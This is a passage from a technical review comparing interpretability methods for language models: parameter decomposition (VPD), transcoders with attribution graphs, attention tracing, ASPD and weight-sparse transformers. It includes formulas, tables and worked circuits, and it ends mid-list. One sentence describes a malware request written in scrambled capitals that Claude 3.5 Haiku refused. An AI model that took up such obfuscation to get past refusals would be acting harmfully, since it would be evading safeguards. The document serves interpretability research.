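D is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they match. B is the number of texts in a batch, T is the number of positions in each text, and N is the number of weights being decomposed. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a count of the important subcomponents. s_c is the sum of gᵖ for one subcomponent over the batch, which is roughly the number of positions where that subcomponent matters.

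The frequency loss is used because a rank-one matrix can still combine two unrelated computations. If a subcomponent is important at eight positions, four for one purpose and four for another, splitting it in two leaves the total importance at 8, so a loss on that total doesn't favor the split. The frequency loss, before averaging, falls from 8 × log₂ 9, about 25.4, to 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, about 18.6. Bushnaq and colleagues added this loss partly because subcomponents in some decompositions seemed to have two unrelated roles, one when the dot product with the read direction was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. They acknowledge having no principled general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

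### The decomposed model

The model is the four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters described earlier. VPD split its 24 layer matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 are alive, meaning their average importance is above one in a million. The model uses an average of 205 of these live subcomponents at each position, or 2.1%. The number used per layer ranges from 19 in the second to 92 in the fourth.

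The decomposition leaves out the vocabulary table, so the answer omits more than half of the model's parameters, including the row for the emitted token, which certainly helps determine its logit. Each of the 205 subcomponents is a pair of vectors with between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers in total, and it generally spreads over every entry of its matrix. An explanation in terms of subcomponents can identify which part of a weight's value mattered, as with the 2 out of 3 in the small matrix, but it rarely excludes a weight altogether.

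The subcomponents don't follow the architecture's divisions either. No subcomponent of the second layer's query and key matrices belongs to only one attention head. One query subcomponent there is important at 96.7% of positions, and one key subcomponent at 99.8%. Together they direct attention to recent tokens in several heads, and removing their interaction eliminates that attention in all of them. This favours the method, because an explanation restricted to whole heads would have to describe the same operation several times.

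Another query subcomponent in the same layer can be active without being important. It responds strongly to forms of "to be" and similar verbs wherever they occur, but it's usually unimportant after "he" or "they" and becomes important after "it" or "there", as in "there is a problem". This is because a query affects the output only through the keys it matches, and this one mainly matches two key subcomponents that respond to words such as "it" and "there".

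How much of the model's behaviour these subcomponents preserve depends on the masks. The table gives the cross-entropy loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct next token) on text that neither the model nor the decomposition was trained on. The last column shows how far into the original training run the model had the same loss. None of the masked versions includes the remainder.

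| What stays in the model | Loss | Share of training compute with the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents in full | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0, in full | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5, in full | 3.02 | 8.0% |

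Keeping only the subcomponents with some importance raises the loss by 0.23, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about a fifth. That is a small increase for a model reduced to 2% of its live subcomponents at each position, but it is substantial for something meant as a complete explanation, because it returns the loss to its level after about 12% of the model's training. The loss is also lower when random fractions of the unimportant subcomponents remain than when all of them are removed, so as a group they evidently contribute something.

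One result supports the claim that the strict test prevents lookup tables. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. A method memorising texts would have used the extra capacity. Transcoders, a rival method that approximates a model's MLPs, used nearly all of theirs.

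### "The princess lost her crown"

The importances described so far cover the model's entire output at every position. Explaining a single token requires a smaller set of subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues find this set by keeping the subcomponents fixed and fitting new importances to one prompt. The fit rewards a high probability for the chosen token at the chosen position, and a penalty on importance removes subcomponents that aren't needed to produce it. Only subcomponents that were already important somewhere on the prompt can enter the set.

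In their main example, the model is given "The princess lost" and assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. They fitted one set of subcomponents under random and adversarial masks, and another under plain masking, which scales each subcomponent by its importance and removes everything outside the set. They did the same for "The prince lost", where the model assigns "his" a probability of 0.512.

| Set | Subcomponents | Plain masking | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
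|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her", fitted with the adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "her", fitted with plain masking | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "his", fitted with the adversary | 160 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The set of six is easy to interpret. It consists of two pathways, which also make the largest positive contributions in the set of 150.

The first pathway has four subcomponents and carries the information that the subject is female. It starts from the embedding of "princess" and passes through one subcomponent in each of the two matrices of the first layer's MLP. The second of these responds to female names and words associated with women, but also to some unrelated contexts, many of them scientific. The signal then reaches a subcomponent of the fourth layer's value matrix, still at the position of "princess". Attention moves it to the position of "lost", where a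 subcomponent of the output matrix writes it to the residual stream and raises the logit of "her". Removing this last subcomponent from the full model changes the top prediction to "his". The query and key subcomponents that direct the attention are important on almost every token, so the model seems to be using a general mechanism for attending to the previous token, not one specific to finding the subject.

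The second pathway depends on the verb and runs from the embedding of "lost" through two subcomponents of the third layer's MLP. The first subcomponent is important mainly on verbs, and the second promotes pronouns that could come next. In the larger set, this pathway also receives input from several verb-related subcomponents in the first layer. It makes a pronoun likely, while the first pathway determines the pronoun's gender.

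The prince prompt supports this reading. Its set of 160 shares 95 subcomponents with the princess set at the same positions, including those of the verb pathway, but lacks the ones that carry femaleness. Plain masking again reduces the set to six subcomponents. The four that connect "prince" with the output respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When the model runs on the princess prompt with only these six, it predicts "his". So "his" seems to be the default, and the princess pathway seems to override it. The two large sets were fitted with different penalties on importance, however, so the difference between their sizes, 150 and 160, means little.

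Six subcomponents on their own give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, and they also predict "her" on a prompt they were not fitted to, "The lady lost". This doesn't show that they alone produced the token, because the adversary can reduce the probability from 0.895 to below 0.0005 just by choosing which of the excluded subcomponents to leave on. Fitting with random masks gives a set of 14, for which the adversary also reduces the probability to below 0.0005. The small set succeeds for the same reason as unit 1 on its own, which is that the subcomponents that favored other tokens are off. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the other subcomponents in the set of 150 probably all play some part, including suppressing competing predictions, but they don't attempt to interpret the whole set.

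The set of 150 is much better supported, but it has two weaknesses. Adversarial masks still lower the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443 after only four steps of optimisation, and more steps would presumably lower it further. Also, the fit rewards a high probability of "her" rather than a match to the original probability, so it doesn't favour keeping subcomponents that only work against the token. This explains why the probability rises to 1.000 when everything else is deleted. In the four-unit network, the equivalent set is units 1 and 2, which guarantee A, rather than units 1, 2 and 3, which preserve the margin. A set that explained why the probability was 0.586 would probably be larger. The same procedure could search for one by matching the full distribution at that position instead of rewarding one token.

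The lines connecting subcomponents into pathways come from gradients, so they show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on this prompt, but not how the second was computed from the first.

### Closing a bracket

The second case confirms that plain deletion can hide necessary parts. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. The adversarially fitted set has 158 subcomponents, most of which seem to specialise in closing brackets or similar marks. The two that contribute most are in the MLPs of the third and fourth layers. Removing the fourth-layer subcomponent from the full model lowers the probability to 0.158, removing the third-layer one lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then favours other closing marks, such as a round bracket, so these two subcomponents appear to determine which kind of bracket comes next.

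Information about the opening bracket has to travel from the first position to the last, and part of it goes through the second layer's attention. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the relevant output subcomponents there from the full model, the probability of ">" fell to 0.015. When they removed the same subcomponents from the set of 158, it fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks, close to the full model's result, but stayed at practically 1.000 under plain masking. Someone who relied on plain masking would have concluded that this attention layer was irrelevant. Fitting with plain masking from the start gives a set of 14, which fails under adversarial masks.

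### How much robustness to demand

One objection to VPD is that its own decomposition fails the strict test. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the adversary for different numbers of steps on 128 texts and measured the KL divergence between the original and masked outputs.

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that ignored its input and gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability could score at most 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,277. At 160 steps and beyond, the masked model does much worse than that, even though every subcomponent that the importance network marks as necessary is fully in place. Taken literally, the sets that VPD finds are therefore not robustly sufficient.

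Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness may be the wrong requirement. In a network with superposition, the computations that an input doesn't use still add a little noise to the output. The noise is harmless as long as it is random, because most of it cancels. The hundred small contributions of 0.1 behave this way. But an adversary can shift the output by 5 by removing all the positive ones and keeping all the negative ones. The strict test would then require all hundred to be in the explanation, though most people would think they don't belong there.

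This reply is reasonable in principle, but it covers less of the evidence than it may seem to. VPD's evaluation makes the adversary keep each subcomponent's r the same across all the texts in a batch, so that it can't exploit the noise on individual inputs. The figure of 40.2 comes from a test with that restriction. A single choice of masks that ruins the output across 128 different texts looks more like a systematic flaw than a lucky arrangement of noise. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much greater robustness is possible and describe their current adversary as fairly primitive.

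They suggest asking which ablations somebody might actually carry out. A person who wants to remove a model's knowledge of biology would switch off the subcomponents that matter in biological texts and want everything else to work as before. The masks for this are very unlikely to coincide with the worst case for an unrelated text. If the decomposition holds up under every ablation that anyone has a reason to perform, its failure under masks optimized for 320 steps to break it may not matter.

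That is probably the right standard for editing a model, but it makes the explanation of a token less clear-cut. Under the strict definition, a set either survived every treatment of the rest or it didn't, whereas the members of the relaxed set depend on how hard the adversary tries. Nobody has yet given a principled reason to choose one number of steps over another. Bushnaq and colleagues accept something close to this. They say that the unused computations really are slightly involved in the output, and that leaving them out gives a mostly faithful and much shorter explanation. They also say they don't know how much robustness is needed for explanations of single inputs to combine into an explanation of the whole model. Being able to combine them was the main argument for the strict definition.

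The demand may also be too strict because VPD groups subcomponents that tend to be important together into larger components only after training. Some mechanisms need two or more subcomponents, which can lie in different matrices. During training, the adversary can switch off part of such a mechanism and leave the rest on, even on inputs where only the mechanism as a whole is unimportant. Grouping the subcomponents earlier would remove this unnecessary test, though it isn't clear how much difference it would make.

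### Is the model sparse enough?

The approach assumes that any one input needs only a small part of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues assume this because a network that used all its mechanisms equally on every input could not be separated into functional parts. But a network might fall between these extremes, with a few parts that matter a great deal and many that each matter a little. In that case, no method could produce a short list of parts that was also complete.

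The average of 205 subcomponents doesn't settle this, because it depends on how strongly training penalized importance. A weaker penalty would have given a larger set, and a stronger one a smaller set that matched the output less well. The loss figures are more informative, and they suggest that the tail matters. Each subcomponent with zero importance has little effect, but deleting all of them removes much of what the model learned late in training. Oskin's count of components also suggests this, since a short list was enough only when opposing contributions could cancel.

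One way to deal with a long tail is to state how precise the explanation is. Bushnaq and colleagues propose replacing the single importance value with a scale of cut-offs, so that one decomposition could yield a short list that roughly reproduces the output and longer lists that reproduce it more exactly. Each tolerated error would then have its own smallest sufficient set. This seems a more accurate way to describe a network whose parts matter by degrees, though it would make the answer more like a ranking than defenders of the smallest sufficient set originally had in mind.

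### The cost of finding the set

VPD's importance network is also roughly eight times as large as the language model it is used to explain, with about 540 million weights based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues report. The decomposition used about 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for the model's own training, so training the importance network alone took roughly twice as much computation as training the model. If these ratios held for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, decomposing it would take more computation than training it.

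The answer also depends on the importance network, which predicts which subcomponents are necessary. The reconstruction losses check those predictions only for the masks used in training. A claim that a subcomponent was unimportant for a token therefore rests on the predictions of a second network that nobody has explained. Fitting to a single prompt reduces this dependence by replacing the predicted importances with ones optimised directly for the token. But the fit starts from the subcomponents that the importance network has already selected, so it can't recover any that were wrongly excluded.

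To reduce the work, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model with respect to a chosen subset of its data, such as a single subject or type of text, and recovering only the subcomponents that matter there. The robustness requirement would then apply only to inputs from that subset. This suits the question of a single token fairly well, since explaining why a model wrote "her" after "The princess lost" doesn't require the subcomponents for Latin verse or computer code. However, explanations found on different subsets would no longer be guaranteed to combine, because nobody would have tested the subcomponents from one subset on text from another.

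## Features first, weights second

In the princess example, Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that carries the information that the subject is female. They learned this by looking at the texts on which the subcomponent was active, many of which contained female names, because they couldn't read it off the subcomponent's 3,840 numbers. Interpreting weights seems to require this step, and that requirement is the main reason for thinking that features come first. If nobody knows what the activations at either end of a weight represent, a list of the weights that produced a token is just a list of numbers and their locations, even if it passes every test of sufficiency. On this view, a complete answer is a graph whose nodes are the features active on the input and whose links are weights.

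A single hidden unit in an MLP often responds to several unrelated things, which is a problem for using these units as nodes. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units and reusing those units for other concepts.

For example, two activations can represent three features if the features are directions at 120 degrees to each other: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A ReLU unit that reads along the first direction receives 1 when only the first feature is active. When only the second or third is active, it receives −0.5 and outputs zero. The network can therefore distinguish the features as long as they rarely occur together. But the first activation is a mixture of all three features, so a weight attached to it acts on all of them and has no clear meaning.

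### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder can find such directions by learning to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. This shows what the activations contain but not how the model computed them. A transcoder imitates the computation, using a wide network with one hidden layer that learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. The hidden units are the features, and a penalty during training keeps most of them at zero on any one token.

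Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ W_decᵏ→ˡ aᵏ, summed over layers k ≤ l

Here xˡ is the stream at layer l, aˡ holds the feature activations and ŷˡ is the prediction of the MLP's output. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Letting each feature write to many layers shortens the graph when similar features would otherwise repeat from layer to layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version needed only features in the first layer.

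The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the figures were 30 million and 235. Being able to train transcoders on models this large is a practical advantage over VPD, whose importance network alone took more computation to train than the small model it was used on. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder for an open model with 2 billion parameters would take about 210 hours to train on a single H100 chip. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues have since released a library for finding feature circuits, described in *Circuit-Tracer* (2025).

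When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with the transcoder, the resulting replacement model had the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because they had left out prompts where the original's top token was wrong or had a probability of at least 80%. Still, a replacement whose top token differs from the original's half the time can't explain the original's output by itself.

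### The graph for one token

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected replacement for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its attention proportions, normalisation divisors and MLP outputs.
2. At every layer and position, add an error term to the transcoder's output that makes up the difference from the MLP's real output.
3. Fix the attention proportions and divisors at their recorded values.
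4. Work backwards from the token's logit and calculate how much each feature contributed to it and to other features.

After step 3, the corrected replacement gives exactly the original's logits, and the only nonlinear functions left are the thresholds of the features themselves. The link from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is a weight obtained by following every linear path between them. The incoming links, together with any fixed bias, add up to the target's value before its threshold. This extends direct logit attribution backwards through the network. The graph's nodes are the active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the candidate outputs and the error terms. Error nodes have outgoing links but no incoming ones, because the method cannot say where the errors came from.

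Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph for this output has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each passes through features that promote the word's first letter in the right place, then through features that promote "DAG" as a whole. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for one word, the letter features that depended on them weakened, as expected from the graph.

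This summary covers only a small part of the full graph, which can have millions of links even for a short prompt. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the links and rescale them so that each node's incoming links sum to 1. If A is the matrix of rescaled links, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of each node on every other along paths of all lengths. They then remove the nodes and links with the least influence on the output. The effect on one acronym prompt depends on the threshold:

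| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the most influential nodes comes from features and tokens instead of errors, with pruned nodes counted as errors. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced through the graph all the way back to the prompt. If a logit gets 75% of its input from one feature, that feature gets 60% of its input from the prompt's tokens, and the rest of both inputs comes from errors, the replacement score is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45.

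On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.78 and 0.37. So even the better graph failed to trace 39% of the influence on the token back to the prompt. The gap can be much larger on unusual text. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

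The links the graph does contain predict effects reasonably well over short distances. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature on the second's activation. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the original model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies compounded over further layers. A long chain of links from prompt to token is therefore less reliable than any single link in it.

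The graph also omits features that stayed inactive because others suppressed them. In Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. An answer about Michael Jordan may depend on this suppression, but the suppressed features won't appear in its graph unless a researcher thinks to add them.

### Explaining where the model attended

Holding the attention proportions fixed leaves a larger gap in the explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues report that this problem made their graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

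Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill much of this gap. Queries and keys are linear functions of the stream, so if the stream at each position is a sum of features, a head's score for two positions is a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for biases and errors:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K gⱼ) + other terms

Here aᵢ and fᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the attending position, and bⱼ and gⱼ are those of a feature at a position it may attend to. In the "Sally" example, the important heads seem to combine a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", only in the input to the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. They had to do this in roughly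 3 to 10% of all heads, possibly because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

Their method has some drawbacks. With 200 active features at each of two positions, a single score has 40,000 terms. A score also doesn't determine an attention proportion, since softmax makes the proportion depend on the scores at other positions too, and researchers still have to look by hand for which of those positions matter. The number of routes through attention heads also grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using sparse autoencoders to place features on the stream at every layer, but the links that pass through MLPs are then no longer linear and may hold only for inputs very similar to the one studied.

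Work in 2026 has continued in this direction. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) attributes attention scores to features in the query and key spaces and measures how much of each score remains unexplained. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) provides an interactive tool for investigating individual attention heads.

### Fixed links and interference

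A link's contribution changes with the input, but part of the weight behind it doesn't. If one feature writes to the stream and a later one reads from it without attention in between, the link's fixed weight is the dot product of the later feature's read direction with the sum of the first feature's write directions over the layers in between. The link contributes this weight times the first feature's activation. Similarly, unit 4 of the four-unit network always has a write weight of 5, but it contributes zero on an input of 2.

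A wiring diagram of all the model's fixed weights would connect most pairs among its millions of features, because the features share a stream with far fewer dimensions and their directions can't all be perpendicular. In the example with three features in two dimensions, every pair overlaps by −0.5, whether or not the concepts are related. If two features are never active together, the weight between them is interference and never affects the output, however large it is. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest fixed links of a feature that promotes the names of games, many were with apparently unrelated concepts.

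They reduce the interference by weighting each link by how the two features behave on real text:

adjusted weight = V(i→j) × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

V is the fixed weight, aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of the source and target, and E is an average over the data. A link with a fixed weight of 0.9 gets an adjusted weight of zero if its two features never occur together. A link with a fixed weight of 0.1 gets 0.6 if the source's activation averages 6 when the target is active. The adjustment made the list for the game feature much easier to interpret. But some tiny fixed weights become important almost entirely because of the data, so the adjusted weight no longer depends on the parameters alone. The adjustment also hides suppression. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two never occur together and the adjusted weight is zero, although the fixed weight has an important effect.

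Studying a narrow task also reduces interference. Ameisen and colleagues examined the fixed links among features active on two-digit addition problems and could interpret most of them. For 36 + 59, Haiku has features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and these have positive fixed links to features for sums ending in 5. Other features estimate the approximate size of the sum, and the two pathways together give 95.

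### A graph of different weights

The fixed links are weights, but most of them don't come from the original model. The graph uses the original embeddings, attention value and output matrices, and unembedding, but the transcoder's own weights replace everything in the MLPs. In a model with the same dimensions as the one VPD decomposed, the MLPs hold two thirds of the weights in the layers, and a transcoder graph would include none of them.

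The central objection from parameter decomposition is that transcoders can carry out computations that the original architecture can't represent. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that transcoders have much wider layers than the original and often use different nonlinear functions. In parameter decomposition, a sum of subcomponents is always a possible setting of the original weights.

The four-unit network shows that this matters even if the replacement is perfect. When the incoming activation x is positive, the first three units add 3x + 2x − 4x = x to the margin. When x is negative, only unit 4 is active, and it adds 5 times the size of x. Two units can therefore replace all four, one with read and write weights of 1 and the other with a read weight of −1 and a write weight of 5. The replacement gives the correct margin on every input and needs no error nodes. Its graph for an input of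 2 has a single path, which contributes 2. But the replacement has nothing that corresponds to unit 3, so nobody could use it to predict that removing unit 3 from the original would raise the margin for that input from 2 to 10.

Ameisen and colleagues accept the general point, writing that even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data might have learned a different function from the model's, which would show up on other inputs. Their cross-layer design adds to the risk. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, and the shorter cross-layer graph omits this. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph is wrong about how the model reached its answer.

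The objection is good, but VPD's own graphs are incomplete in another way. Once the attention proportions and errors are fixed, a transcoder graph gives a rule for calculating each feature from its incoming links, which VPD's gradient-based links don't provide. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could calculate the model's output from their graph without running the model. They also note that gradients can underestimate an influence that passes through attention when one position already receives nearly all the attention.

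### VPD compared with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the methods on their four-layer model by replacing all four MLPs at once and measuring how much the model's loss rose for a given number of active parts. The parts aren't directly comparable, since a cross-layer feature writes to several layers and VPD needs subcomponents in two matrices for each MLP. So they counted active parts per module, per reconstructed MLP output, and by the total number of active parameters. VPD had the lower loss at a given count under all three measures.

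This comparison favoured VPD, because VPD trains on the model's final output while transcoders normally train to match each layer's activations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained new transcoders on the final output as well, VPD's overall advantage disappeared. The results depended on whether each transcoder received the original model's activations or activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders. The table shows the rise in loss for ordinary transcoders and VPD.

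| Trained on | Tested on original activations | Tested with errors passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, original activations | 0.18 at best | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders, errors passed on | about 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | about 0.32 to 0.42 | about 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for and failed badly under the others. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had learned to compensate for particular errors instead of approximating each MLP. That seems right, and it supports the objection that a replacement can match the model's output while computing it differently. But it applies mainly to transcoders trained on the final output, and Ameisen and colleagues trained theirs differently. The transcoders were also trained on only 500 million tokens, compared with about 13 billion for VPD, so it is hard to say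 how much of VPD's original advantage came from the method.

The evidence on feature splitting is more favourable to VPD. As a transcoder's dictionary grows, it tends to replace a general feature with several narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that makes Haiku say "during" and found none that was active on all twelve of their test prompts. Larger transcoders had even narrower features. To get around this, the researchers group similar features by hand. At the extreme, splitting produces the lookup table that VPD's strict test rules out.

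To measure splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues matched parts from small and large dictionaries by their write directions. In a transcoder with about 4,000 features, 57% of the features had more than one match in a version with about 32,000. Only 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents had more than one match when the number available rose eightfold. VPD's figure is probably low in part because subcomponents from separate VPD runs resemble each other less overall. The number of subcomponents in use stayed stable as capacity grew, which is better evidence that VPD avoids splitting.

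### Decomposing weights by what they read and write

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) combines the two approaches in a method called Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD). Like VPD, ASPD looks for rank-one pieces of a weight matrix, each with a read direction v and a write direction u. It also ties each piece to one feature of the model's activations.

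Ideally, this would mean removing every feature and every piece in turn to see which affect each other. With 36,864 of each, there are about 1.4 billion pairs to test at every training step. ASPD uses a shortcut. A single sparse encoder reads the residual stream, and each of its outputs both represents a feature and switches one piece of the matrix on or off. If g_c is 1 when piece c is on and 0 otherwise, the predicted output of the matrix for an input x is

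ŷ = Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c

Training minimises the error in this prediction and the error in reconstructing the stream from the same features. Because the first error is measured at the matrix, the training signal doesn't need to pass back through the rest of the model, which makes the method more practical for large models. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case in which the encoder's directions are also the read directions.

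They tested the methods on one matrix from each of three models, with an average of 32 active pieces per token. To test interpretability, they showed a language model four texts on which one piece was active and a fifth on which another piece was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. To test editing, they took the pieces most closely tied to one feature out of the weights and measured how selectively this changed the feature, compared with removing random pieces.

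| Method | Odd one out: GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B | Edit vs random: GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

VPD does no better than chance on the two larger models, but Cao and colleagues trained these versions themselves, one matrix at a time. VPD might do better with more tuning or when applied to a whole model. The transcoder's results are more informative. It matched or beat ASPD on some of the tests, so the benefit seems to come more from tying weights to activations in general than from ASPD's particular design. Even the best edits were not very selective in absolute terms. On Qwen, the target feature changed only about 5% as much as the other features did.

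Cao and colleagues also used ASPD to decompose all 72 layer matrices of GPT-2 small, then studied a well-known circuit with the result. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model has to predict "Mary". Earlier work had identified attention heads that detect the repeated name and others that steer the model away from it. With ASPD, they found pieces of the output matrices in layers 3 and 5 that respond to repetition, and pieces of a value matrix in layer 8 that read their output. Removing one query piece and one key piece from the layer 8 head largely suppressed its usual attention pattern. To find such connections, they multiply the dot product of one piece's write direction and another's read direction by a measure of how strongly the first is active when the second is active. This score is close to the adjusted weight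 for transcoder features, and it is an average over many texts, not the contribution to one token.

ASPD comes closer than a transcoder graph to identifying the original weights, because its pieces have the same shape as the matrices they describe and researchers can subtract them directly. But its training doesn't require the pieces to add up to the original matrix, or to be harmless when switched on where they aren't needed. Cao and colleagues tried adding VPD's versions of these requirements but left them out because the effects were mixed or negative. The editing results suggest that many of the pieces correspond to something in the real weights, but the explanation could still fail if an adversary switched the unused pieces back on.

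## Models trained so that few weights are involved

The methods so far start from a finished model and look for readable parts in it, so the way the model stores its computations limits their explanations. VPD's subcomponents spread over whole matrices, and transcoders replace the MLP weights with others. A developer could instead train a model with few weights to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero.

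A weight of zero passes nothing on, so it can't have contributed to any token. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 99.9% of the parameters can be ruled out without choosing a baseline, training an importance network or building a dictionary of features. The remaining weights are entries of the model's own matrices. Sparsity should also discourage superposition, because a neuron with a handful of connections has little room to mix unrelated concepts, and spreading one concept over many neurons would require more of the few available weights. The central hypothesis of OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) is that a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections, will be easier to understand.

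The two-unit equivalent of the four-unit network shows the appeal of using few weights. On an input of 2, two weights account for the whole margin, and no contributions cancel. Training with a limit on the number of nonzero weights should favour networks like this one.

### Forcing weights to zero

Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code, most of them with eight layers and 2,048 entries, or channels, in the residual stream. After each ordinary training update, the software keeps the largest entries of each weight matrix, by absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. The fraction kept is the same for every matrix and falls steadily from 100% during the first half of training. A weight that has been set to zero can return, because the optimiser still calculates a gradient for it and a later update may make it large enough to keep. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000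 is nonzero at the end of training.

The models also limit activations, keeping roughly the largest quarter at each step inside a layer. One component, a table of about 4.2 million numbers, is exempt from the limit on weights. It has a row for each of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary and adds a fixed score to every possible next token, depending only on the latest one. Only one number in the table affects a given candidate at a given position. With this table, the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow each other.

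### Pruning the model for one task

A sparse model still uses all its nonzero weights on every pass, so researchers have to find the ones that matter for a particular behaviour. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A circuit's nodes are MLP neurons, single entries of query, key or value vectors, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes.

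1. Give every node a switch that is either on or off, the same for all prompts and positions.
2. Replace the activation of each node that is off with its average over the training data.
3. Adjust the switches by gradient descent to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on.
4. Choose the smallest set with a loss of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

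A removed node therefore still sends a constant to later nodes. This keeps the rest of the model closer to normal operation than a zero would, but the weights that normally produce those constants don't appear in the circuit. The circuit explains how the model distinguishes one kind of prompt from another, but not the whole logit.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model and a dense model that predicted Python code about equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given task loss. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance.

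### Closing a quotation mark

In the simplest published circuit, the prompt contains an opening bracket followed by a single or double quotation mark, and the model has to close the string with the same mark. The computation has four steps:

1. The embeddings put single quotes on one channel of the stream and double quotes on another.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP combine these channels. One responds to either mark and writes to channel 985, the "quote detector". The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, and writes to channel 460, the "quote type classifier".
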